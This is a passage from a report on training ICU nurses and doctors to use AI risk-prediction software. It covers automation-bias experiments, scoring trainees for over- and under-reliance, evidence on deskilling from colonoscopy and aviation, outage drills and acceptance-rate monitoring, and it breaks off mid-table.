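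The improvement is encouraging, but it came from a change to the display rather than a lesson, and it is unclear which of the two cues helped. An ICU would also need a second system that can detect the first one's errors, since a green light beside a wrong output could make staff more likely to accept it. Neither trial measured what anyone did at the bedside.

### Experiencing failures

People seem to learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing that failures happen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, named the cause and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, but they also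 had two other tasks.

All of them first spent four hours practising without the aid. Before they used it, the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check. During training with the aid, half of the students met two faults out of ten that it failed to detect. The other half saw it handle all ten correctly. The researchers had everyone write down each fault and gave them feedback after every 20 minutes, so that students found out about faults they had missed. (Nurses would need the same help.)

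In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The second group also checked more often while the aid was silent, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

The difference between the groups had disappeared by the time the aid missed another fault, which 22% and 18% of the students overlooked. The first group had apparently learned from the earlier miss, which in an ICU would have involved a real patient.

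The training did not protect students from a different kind of error. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarize, found the reverse.

| Failures during training | Checks while the aid was silent | Checks of its diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
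| Missed faults | More | No change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No change | More |

A nurse who has practised with false alerts may be no better at noticing when the system fails to alert, and a doctor who has practised with both kinds of error may still accept a wrong dose recommendation. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of the system.

Practice that includes wrong diagnoses does not prevent all later errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then 5 or 20 correct ones, then another wrong one. The other half received only the last wrong diagnosis. It misled nine of the students who had seen no earlier failure (20.4%) and two of those who had (4.5%).

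Five of these 11 students had opened all the information they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong, but four of the five seemed not to have properly taken it in. A trainer who watches only where someone clicks, or whether a nurse walks to the bed, will count such a check as good. It helps to have trainees say what they found and whether it fits the output: "The cuff reads 92 over 55, the same as at seven, so the arterial reading is probably wrong."

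These experiments don't explain why Bahner and colleagues' students followed the wrong diagnosis much more often than Reichenbach and colleagues' students did. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. If that skill protects people from following wrong advice, a unit should check that clinicians can work without the software before teaching them to use it.

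The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both the review and these experiments, and their findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". A fall from nine errors to two is still useful. It is less certain that the effect would last, because Reichenbach and colleagues tested their students within about two hours of the first failure, whereas a nurse may go months between events that the AI misses.

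### Twenty recorded cases

Recordings let trainees practise handling the software's failures without putting anyone at risk. Suppose each trainee works through 20 recordings. Each recording stops just after the software shows an output, or when it should have given an alert but didn't. The trainee sees the trends, laboratory results and notes that staff had at that time, can ask for examination findings, and then says what she would do.

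| Case | What the trainee finds | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| False alert | Cardiovascular score up from 1.3 to 4.4; arterial pressure down; cuff pressure unchanged, child warm and alert | Correct the sensor, give no fluid, set a time to check again |
| Silent miss | Respiratory score 1.3; breathing rate up from 28 to 44, nostrils flaring | Call the doctor now and do not offer the score as reassurance |
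| Stale data | Low sepsis score; last blood count nine hours old; new fever and confusion | Treat the patient as unassessed by the software and ask for a doctor's review and new tests |
| Correct alert | Score rising for two hours; cool hands, less urine, new lactate high | Call the doctor, look for the cause and prepare to treat |

Scoring should start after the trainee has checked the patient. A nurse who walks to the bed because of a false alert has made no mistake, but she makes one if she examines a well child and still treats him for low blood pressure. "Following" an output therefore means accepting it as true after having a chance to check it.

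Suppose the output is correct in 12 of the 20 cases and wrong in 8, and two trainees give these answers:

| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Right decisions | 11 + 3 = 14 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Total score | 70% | 70% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong outputs followed) | 63% | 13% |
| Under-reliance (share of correct outputs rejected) | 8% | 42% |

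The total does not show that the two trainees need different training. Trainee A mostly over-relies on the AI, so before she accepts an output, she should practise naming one finding that would show it to be wrong and then looking for that finding. Trainee B mostly under-relies on it, so she should go back over the five correct outputs she rejected and see which measurements had changed before she noticed anything herself. A lecture about AI errors might help A, but it would probably make B under-rely even more.

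Eight wrong outputs are too few to label anyone with confidence. A's result of 5 out of 8 is consistent with a true rate of following wrong outputs anywhere from about 24% to 91%. B's result is consistent with a rate from almost 0% to 53%, so the two ranges overlap. A second session with new cases would show whether the pattern is stable. The teacher should also check which outputs misled A. If all five were silent misses, she may handle alerts well and need only the lesson about silence.

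A trainee may also agree with a wrong output because she would have made the same mistake alone. To check for this, the teacher can have her write down her judgement in some cases before the output appears. The answer-first procedure is therefore useful in training, whether or not it helps on the unit.

Whether A or B is safer depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. If both kept the same habits with software that made 1,000 treatment suggestions, 50 of them wrong, A would follow 31 wrong suggestions and reject 79 correct ones, while B would follow 6 wrong ones and reject 396 correct ones. A would decide correctly 89% of the time and B 60%, so B would be safer only if following a wrong suggestion did more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which might be true of a tenfold overdose. In practice, neither would keep exactly the same habits, because people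 adjust to how often a system is wrong.

### Too many errors in training

That adjustment causes a problem when 40% of the outputs in a training session are wrong. Teachers need a high error rate to see how each trainee handles errors, because at the example unit's real rate, a trainee would have to work through almost 1,200 patient-shifts without an alert to encounter eight missed events. But she may leave the session believing that the software is wrong 40% of the time, and start to reject good outputs or spend time checking them when her other patients need that time more.

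The overall percentage is also too crude, because alerts and silence are wrong at very different rates. Suppose the eight wrong outputs are four false alerts and four failures to alert, and the 12 correct ones are four true alerts and eight cases where the system rightly gave no alert.

| | Wrong in the session | Wrong in the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 4 of 8 (50%) | 97 of 121 (80%) |
| No alert | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6 of 879 (0.7%) |

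A trainee who based her expectations on the session would trust alerts too much. She would also trust the absence of an alert far too little, because she would expect one in three patients without an alert to deteriorate, almost 50 times the real figure.

Lower trust isn't always a fault. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a single early failure sharply lowered students' trust. It recovered slowly over the following correct diagnoses but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. The students with lower trust checked slightly more of the relevant information (97% compared with 92%), did not take significantly longer and made fewer errors. However, they had met only one failure rather than eight. Training with one or two failures of each kind may be enough to change behaviour, and a session with many more is better used for measurement.

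To correct the distortion, a course leader should first tell trainees that she has added errors, and give them the unit's real figures separately for alerts and for periods without an alert. This may not be enough, since a warning alone did little for the students in the first experiment and there is no obvious reason why reassurance alone would do more. A second session should therefore use unselected recordings. At the unit's real rates, forty patient-shifts would contain about five alerts, four of them false, and usually no missed event. Trainees would then experience how often the software is right and how easily their attention drifts when it is.

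It also helps to explain why each failure happened, so that trainees learn when to distrust the software instead of distrusting it in general. For example, a trainee who learns that a score was wrong because the blood count was nine hours old can distrust scores based on old blood counts.

The leader can then check for leftover distrust by asking how many of 100 alerts are true, and how many of 1,000 patients without an alert will have the event during the shift. The answers are about 20 and 7. A nurse who answers 300 to the second question has learned the session's error rate and needs more time with ordinary recordings. Asking is better than assuming that the correction worked, because none of these experiments tested such a correction.

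### Practising disagreement

Automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, so a second person may not protect a patient from the first person's mistake. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, a nurse's scripted objections rarely changed a doctor's decision. The objections could be right or wrong, so doctors were sometimes correct to keep their original decision.

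Nurses learning CoMET worried that doctors would not welcome a call about a raised score. *Principles for Real-World Implementation* describes one nurse who noticed a worrying change in a patient's breathing before the vital signs had changed much. The respiratory score had risen over four hours to five times the average risk, which gave her more confidence to call. An X-ray showed unsuspected pneumonia.

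If the score had stayed at 1, she would have made the same observation but been less confident in it, and she might have waited. A score that helps nurses speak up when it is high may keep them quiet when it is low, so teams should practise speaking up when the score is low at least as often as when it is high.

One training scenario needs a nurse, a resident and a mannequin or an actor. The child is breathing hard, the respiratory score is 1.3, and the resident, who is busy with an admission, says by phone that the score looks fine. The nurse has to describe what she sees, ask for an examination now and call the attending physician if the resident refuses. The resident has to learn to ask about the patient before the score. In a second scenario, they swap positions. The score is 4.5, and the resident wants to give fluid, but the nurse suspects a sensor fault. Planted errors should appear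 only in simulations and recordings, never on a live display.

The debriefing should establish who knew what, who said it aloud and how long the child waited for an examination. If there are enough teams, the unit can run the first scenario as a small experiment, showing the low score to half of them and a blank screen to the others. If nurses who see the score call later than those who don't, the score is discouraging them from speaking up.

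*Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care*, a viewpoint published in August 2026, proposes a related exercise called an "AI sign-out drill". Team members receive a handover summary written by AI and have to trace its main claims to the source data, find what is missing, state what is uncertain and decide what would make them stop and escalate. In the example given, a fluent summary leaves out a patient's rising need for drugs to support blood pressure. The viewpoint reports no trial of the drill, but the exercise would also suit the handover of risk scores.

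### The first weeks at the bedside

The clearest evidence that ICU nurses can learn to read a continuous display comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Some critically ill patients have seizures without visible convulsions, and specialists may not review the EEG for hours. Software can condense the recording into coloured trend graphs that show, for example, how strong each frequency is over time. Nurses interpret these graphs themselves rather than judging a ready-made risk score, but both tasks involve watching a changing display on a busy unit.

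At Duke, nurses in a neurological ICU attended a standardized training session and then read the graphs at the bedside every hour, while specialists continued their usual reviews. *Electrographic Seizure Detection by Neuroscience Intensive Care Unit Nurses* (Kaleem, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the nurses' readings had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 92% compared with specialist review. The review *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* reports that there were 65 nurses and that they found seizures 132 minutes sooner than standard practice did. If the specificity applies to each hourly reading, this faster detection came with about two false alarms a day for each patient without seizures.

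An interim report, *Early Electrographic Seizure Detection by Neuro ICU Nurses* (2020), gave a sensitivity of 95.8%. Its figures are consistent with nurses recognizing seizures in 23 of 24 hours, all from six patients. The later fall to 74% suggests that a handful of events is too few to judge whether a unit's staff are competent.

Mass General's *Training Critical Care Nurses to Perform Seizure Screening Is Feasible* reported similar results. After one hour of training, nurses detected seizures with moderate sensitivity and about twice the false-positive rate of neurophysiologists. Because these studies compared trained nurses with specialists, they show how well the nurses performed but not how much the training helped. They also didn't test what nurses do when software gives them a wrong interpretation.

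Supervised use of a prediction system could follow the Duke design. For the first few weeks, the nurse records her own judgement at set times, before she looks at the score, and an experienced colleague who hasn't seen her judgement assesses some of the same patients. They compare notes the same day. The colleague should choose mostly patients without an alert, because staff will discuss the alerts anyway.

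Supervision can't replace the recorded cases, because in a few weeks each nurse will probably encounter only a handful of alerts and no missed event. But a supervisor can see whether the nurse still examines patients on time when the unit is busy, which no classroom exercise tests well.

### Refreshers and updates

The CoMET team planned two follow-up sessions in the first month, one a month for at least the next two months, and then one every quarter. In six French ICUs, nurses and doctors took a test and a classroom course in reading EEG, then online sessions 1, 15, 30 and 90 days later (Legriel, Jacq and colleagues, 2020, *Teaching the basics of bedside electroencephalography to critical care staffs*). Both plans schedule more sessions early, when people forget fastest and have the most questions. Neither suits residents who join the unit for two months just after a quarterly session,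 so these residents need the recorded cases before their first night shift.

A model update is a reason to retrain clinicians, even between scheduled sessions. At Michigan, an alert from version 1 of the Epic model raised a patient's estimated risk from 30% to only about 45%, while an alert from version 2 raised it to about 60%. A doctor who had sensibly learned to give version 1's alerts little weight would under-rely on version 2, especially after long experience with version 1.

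A refresher after an update can be short if the unit chooses the cases well. The software team runs the old and new versions on the same recordings and picks ten patients for whom the outputs differ. Staff assess those patients, then see both outputs and learn where the change matters. The course leader also has to remove old failures from the teaching material once developers have fixed them, because nurses who keep guarding against them waste time and trust the system too little. New thresholds, muting rules or laboratory connections also require a refresher and a check of the teaching material, even if the model is unchanged.

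### A fair test of the course

Satisfaction forms and knowledge quizzes are inexpensive, but a nurse can enjoy a course, explain automation bias perfectly and still skip a scheduled patient examination. A better test would randomly assign nurses to either the usual introduction or a course in which they practise handling AI failures, with equal teaching time. Three months later, both groups would work through new recordings and a simulation with a heavy workload. The cases should include correct outputs, to reveal whether the course has only made nurses suspicious of the AI, and at least one kind of failure that neither group has practised.

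Such a trial may need more people than one unit employs. In the spacecraft simulation, the effect on overlooked faults was large enough to detect with about ten students in each group. But suppose 40% of nurses overlook a planted miss after the usual introduction and 25% do after the new course. If each nurse saw one planted miss, the trial would need about 150 nurses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several cases per nurse would reduce that number, as would a larger effect, but most ICUs would still have to run the trial jointly with others that use the same software.

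## How deskilling arises and how to keep unaided skill

A nurse can finish a good course able to judge patients without the software, then gradually lose that ability by working with it every day. Whether a countermeasure is worth the staff time depends on how this loss happens and, to some extent, on whether it happens at all. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy and aviation, not intensive care.

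### Three routes

The simplest way clinicians lose skill is by practising less, as with the experienced nurse who starts her rounds at the top of the ranked list. *Ontological deskilling* describes a common account of this in the medical literature, in which clinicians who hand over a task lose the chance to repeat it, correct themselves and consolidate what they know.

A nurse can also lose skill while examining as many patients as before, if the software's cues replace her own search. When the respiratory score rises, she listens to the patient's chest, finds what she expected and doesn't notice that the patient's feet are cold. She gets practice in confirming problems but not in finding them, and a count of her examinations wouldn't show this.

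The remaining route is never-skilling, which can affect experienced clinicians as well as trainees. Greengrass notes that nobody is equally expert in every part of their practice. A doctor with 20 years in adult intensive care who starts to care for children after heart surgery is a beginner with those patients, and she may remain a beginner if a display ranks them for her.

| Skill | Less practice | Cues replace the search | Never practised unaided |
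|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deterioration | The nurse no longer ranks her patients herself | She examines only what the raised score points to | A new nurse has never chosen whom to see first without scores |
| Interpreting haemodynamics (blood pressure and flow) | The doctor seldom works out why the pressure is low | She starts from the treatment the software suggests | A resident has never chosen between fluid and noradrenaline alone |
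| Adjusting a ventilator | The machine lowers its own support | Staff wait for a message that the patient can breathe alone | A trainee has never judged this herself |

A nurse who has come to follow cues needs to practise searching before the cue appears, because doing more examinations prompted by cues won't help her.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel. The software switched on and off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those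 from the three months after.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of unaided examinations (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

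It is much harder to show that the software caused the fall. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, lower than their unaided rate of 28.4% a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought 28.4% up to roughly 34%. So detection seems to have been low both with and without the software. This could be because the doctors had become worse at searching or because the patients had fewer adenomas.

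The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on the waiting list. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come, and they had no comparison centre that worked without the software over the same months.

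The doctors might also have been rushing, as appointments rose from 795 to 1,382. But screening patients would otherwise have filled the extra appointments, so the total workload may have risen by much less. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which would help to settle this.

If the software was responsible, it seems more likely that doctors searched less carefully without it than that they lost skill through lack of practice. Unaided examinations fell by less than a fifth, from 795 to 648, and it is hard to believe that this made doctors with decades of experience forget how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with the software,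 and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may be making less effort without having lost any skill. The patient is no better off than if the skill were lost, but the remedy is different, because the doctor doesn't need a refresher course to regain the ability. To tell the two problems apart, researchers could ask doctors to search recorded examinations as thoroughly as they can. If the doctors did as well as before, they would still have the skill.

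Two details in the results also call for caution. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), though there were so few that the true rate could have fallen by nearly half. Five of the 19 doctors, the only women in the group, accounted for about two thirds of the fall in detections. Their detection rate fell from an unusually high 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Regression to the mean, in which an exceptionally good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, may explain some of the women's fall. It wouldn't explain the fall in the average of all 19 unless the whole group had been lucky in the first three months.

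Sánchez seems roughly right to class the finding as a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or a weak design that needs confirmation.

### Attempts to find the same effect

Two later publications did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre in Japan that installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. The centre had 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

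| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013 | 4,712, half of them unaided |
| Unaided work took place | On days between days with the software | After the software had gone | In rooms without the software |
| What counted as detection | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of at least 5 mm | Any adenoma |
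| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | No decline over three years |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant, but the trial doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have detected a loss if software mainly makes doctors less thorough about tiny polyps. Such a pattern would fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

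Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once the software is gone. The Japanese results don't fit this explanation well, because those endoscopists also worked with and without software during the same period and did not get worse. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and the long-term trend could have hidden a dip in the first few months. The Japanese study was also not randomized.

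Together, the three studies make a large and permanent loss of skill among experienced endoscopists unlikely, but a smaller or temporary loss remains possible. For an ICU, a temporary loss would matter most, because staff lose the software only for short periods, such as an afternoon, and are expected to manage without it.

### Which skills fade in pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so studying them can show how it affects skill over a longer time. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such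 as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognizing instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

If the same holds in intensive care, a nurse who has relied on a display for five years will still take a blood pressure well. She will have more difficulty tracking how two patients change over a shift or noticing that a sensor is wrong, which are the tasks that prediction software takes over first.

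Nobody tested these pilots before they had used automation, which weakens the experiment. Working out a position without a map may be harder than holding an altitude, and the pilots may never have been very good at it. The link with mind wandering is more useful because it suggests that people keep a skill partly by following what the automation does.

Hand-flying skill can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a manual landing approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two experiments are compatible if manual control fades slightly but remains adequate, while skill at the thinking tasks fades enough to cause errors.

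Long use of software can also make people forget whole procedures. The information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes accountants who had worked with an automated system for more than ten years (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). After the company removed the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

### What nobody seems to have measured in intensive care

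The reviews don't point to any study that tested whether intensive care staff became worse at spotting deterioration, interpreting haemodynamics or adjusting a ventilator after months with software that helps them, though one may exist. Natali's systematic review included 22 papers about deskilling in medicine. They were interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces, so they recorded what people expect or fear, not how well anyone performed.

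Automated ventilators would be a good place to look for deskilling. Staff wean a recovering patient by gradually reducing the ventilator's support until the patient can breathe alone, but some ventilators do this automatically, under closed-loop control. *Decisional responsibility for mechanical ventilation and weaning*, a survey from 2011, reported that 319 of 586 European ICUs already used an automated mode.

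Cochrane's *Can automated systems reduce the time people spend on breathing machines* covers 62 trials with 5,052 patients. Automated weaning probably shortens an adult's time on the ventilator by about 1.7 days and makes little or no difference to deaths. The review reports only patient outcomes, so it doesn't show whether a nurse who has used automated weaning for two years can still wean a patient on an ordinary ventilator.

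Eye tracking gives a small hint about how staff behave with a closed-loop ventilator. In *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses*, intensive care nurses looked mostly at the familiar settings and numbers while the ventilator was running, and paid less attention to its new monitoring panels. The researchers concluded that nurses need training on the new panels. The result can also be read more favourably, since the nurses were still following the measurements they would need if they had to take over, although this doesn't show that they would know how to respond to them.

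Lenharo reports a US survey, published in June 2026, in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey doesn't show that they have lost skills, since they may be concerned because they have noticed a change in themselves or because they have read about the Polish study. A unit might use the figures to argue that staff would accept regular practice, but not that they need it.

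A proper study would test how well nurses and doctors work without the software before their unit gets it, and again after six and twelve months. It would also test staff at the same times in similar units that are still waiting for the software. If only the first group got worse, the software would be the likely cause. The Polish study lacked this comparison.

### Whether the loss matters

Some doctors think the worry about deskilling is exaggerated. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls wondering how colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, and didn't know how to open an abdomen, would deal with complications. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology has improved so much that surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

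The same argument applies in intensive care. If automated weaning gets patients off the ventilator sooner, a unit that made its staff wean by hand to keep in practice would keep some patients on the machine longer than necessary. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a 2024 review found that closed-loop systems chose ventilator settings at least as well as ICU staff did, though the studies it covered were small. Clinicians have dropped many skills without regret, and maintaining an obsolete one takes staff time away from patients.

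Software outages are the usual reason given for keeping unaided skill, but on their own they are a fairly weak one. Eric Poon of Duke Health says in Tanner's article that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and asks which skills clinicians need to retain. But if the 20-bed unit's prediction software were unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, only roughly 110 of the unit's 21,900 or so annual patient-shifts (60 a day) would fall in an outage. With an event in 3% of patient-shifts, about three patients a year would deteriorate while the software was down.

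Over the same year, the software would miss about 130 events while working normally, because it misses 6 events per 1,000 patient-shifts. Staff therefore need to spot deterioration unaided about 40 times as often when the software is running as when it is down. Chehade's argument works for a tool that does the whole job, but not for one that misses a fifth of the events and leaves nurses to find them.

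Software can also become less accurate over the years as patients, treatments and laboratory methods change. This is often given as another reason to keep clinicians skilled, though they may be badly placed to notice the decline. Sánchez observes that a clinician can recognize an output that plainly contradicts the patient in front of her, but in the one case examined, nobody noticed during routine use that predicted risks had drifted across a whole group of patients. A unit needs statistics to find that kind of error, and skilled staff to work without the software once it has been switched off, perhaps for months.

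A stronger reason to keep unaided skill is that doctors need it to supervise the software. A doctor can reject a wrong suggestion only if she has some idea of what a right one would look like, and if she learned from the software, her idea may contain the same mistake. *Deskilling dilemma* adds that clinicians who have had few chances to work things out for themselves may do well in familiar, well-supported situations but struggle in new ones. A model trained on past patients is also least reliable in new situations.

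A unit can therefore limit the skills it preserves to those staff need to catch what the software misses, recognize a wrong output or keep patients safe during an outage. Staff need to be able to examine a breathless child for all three reasons. The same is true of recognizing that a patient on an automated ventilator is tiring and knowing how to take over. They don't need to calculate a composite risk score by hand for any of these reasons.

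### Practising without the software

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish study and the Norwegian trial, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The most detailed proposal is *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), by clinicians at Moorfields Eye Hospital's research centre, University College London and other institutions, together with flight safety staff at Lufthansa. It recommends a minimum amount of work without AI, regular measurement of clinicians' unaided performance, delayed access to AI for trainees, unannounced periods without AI and compulsory time in simulators. The paper bases these measures on experience in aviation and does not test any of them in a hospital.

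Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. Similarly, at the start of a quiet ICU shift, each nurse could note whom she is most worried about and why before opening the display. The software would keep running and the charge nurse would still receive its alerts, so patients would not lose protection.

The evidence for unaided practice is indirect. The findings on long-haul pilots suggest that recent practice matters. But the Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without the software, far more than any hospital is likely to require, and their detection still fell. If the fall was real, unaided work alone did not protect them. One reason may be that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma doesn't find out. A nurse who ranks her patients should therefore find out whether she was right. She can't rely on the display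 for this, because the software may also be wrong, but she could reread her note at the end of the shift and compare it with what happened to the patients.

Quiet shifts also contain few deteriorations. A nurse who works 15 shifts a month with two patients per shift, and does one shift in ten without AI predictions, would have three unaided patient-shifts a month. If 3% of patient-shifts include a deterioration, she would see one unaided about every 11 months. These shifts can keep up her habit of looking, but they give her almost no practice in recognizing a patient who is getting worse. She needs recorded cases for that practice, and two sessions a year with eight deteriorating patients each would give her more of it in one year than ten years of unaided shifts.

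### Rehearsing an outage

There seems to be no published trial of downtime drills with prediction software, so a unit has to judge them by what it learns from running them. In a simple version, the software team blanks the displays in one half of the unit for two hours. A nurse in another room keeps watching the scores and calls if a patient's score crosses the limit. Observers record how long staff take to notice that the scores have gone, who takes charge and which patients get examined.

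The drill should also test whether staff know how their work changes without the software. A downtime plan of "continue as normal" is wrong because the absence of an alert no longer indicates lower risk. The average patient's risk is 3%, compared with 0.7% for a patient without an alert when the software is running. By the earlier formula, this roughly halves the best interval between checks, from an illustrative 4.4 hours to 2.1. A nurse with two patients would spend about 20 more minutes per shift on checks.

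Ong and colleagues favour surprise breaks from AI predictions. These show how staff usually perform, rather than what they can do when prepared for an announced drill. On a live unit, however, a nurse who is already stretched may not have 20 minutes to spare. It would be safer to tell staff that breaks will occur some time in the month, and to cancel one if the unit is full. Simulation can provide the remaining practice.

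### Trainees

Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. Lenharo describes a randomized trial that partly supports this. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who had used the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, a skill that doctors also need when they supervise software.

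Medical trainees don't always learn less with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with detection software had better quality measures once they worked independently. The study used existing records and included only six endoscopists. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney with a surgical robot. The group shown the path an expert's instrument would take did better in three tests without that guidance.

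The coding assistant could write the answer, whereas the surgical trainees still had to make every stitch. Trainees may learn more from help that shows them how to do a task than from help that does it for them, though nobody has tested this in intensive care. If they do, a treatment suggestion is a greater risk to a resident's learning than a risk score, because the score still leaves her to find the cause and choose the treatment.

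Delaying access can also harm patients, since beginners may gain most from the software. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients while using it, compared with 31.9% before. Experienced endoscopists did not improve. Without the software, the beginners might have missed such polyps in roughly eight more of every hundred patients.

These beginners showed no clear loss or gain in skill when they later worked without the software. By then they had about 17 months more experience than in the first phase, so they might have been expected to improve. The software may have slowed their learning, or they may already have been near their limit at this task. The trial can't show which, because it had no comparison group of beginners who never had the software.

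For an ICU, a reasonable compromise is to leave the alerts on for everyone but withhold treatment suggestions from residents until they have entered their own plans. Residents who pass an unaided test on recorded cases could then see suggestions without entering a plan first. A test is a better criterion than a fixed number of months, because two residents with the same time in the unit may have seen very different patients.

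### Testing unaided skill

Without regular testing, a unit can't know whether any of its other measures are working, although testing alone doesn't maintain a skill. Ong and colleagues note that regular testing of qualified clinicians is rare. One of the few examples they give is the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly measures how accurately its staff grade images.

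Such a test works better for a unit than for an individual. A nurse who judges recorded cases correctly 80% of the time will get about 16 out of 20 right, but could easily score 14 or 18 by chance, so a drop of two cases from one year to the next is very weak evidence that her skill has declined. If 40 nurses each judge 20 cases, the unit has 800 answers, and a fall of six percentage points, as large as the one in Poland, would probably show. Each test needs new cases that are as difficult as those in the first test, given before the software arrived.

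Most people try hard in a test. If staff have lost effort rather than skill, as may have happened in Poland, they could score as well as ever on recorded cases but check patients less carefully on an ordinary night. The unit can look for this by comparing test results with what staff do during a surprise break in the predictions or a real outage, alongside its routine monitoring. Good test results but late examinations would mean that the nurses still have the skill but have stopped using it. The unit should then review its checking schedule and staffing before paying for another course.

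## Checking how staff use the system after launch

A unit needs records from daily work to find out how staff use the system when nobody is testing them. Karraz and Shahin argue that two equally accurate systems can affect patients quite differently, depending on how clinicians use them. The easiest measure of use to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that staff followed, but it means little unless the unit also knows how often the system was right.

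### Why a 90% acceptance rate can be good or bad

Suppose doctors accept 900 of 1,000 treatment suggestions. The table shows the best and worst decisions that could produce this figure.

| Suggestions that were right | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0 wrong accepted, 90 right rejected | 10 wrong accepted, 100 right rejected |
| 900 | 0 wrong accepted, 0 right rejected | 100 wrong accepted, 100 right rejected |
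| 700 | 200 wrong accepted, 0 right rejected | 300 wrong accepted, 100 right rejected |

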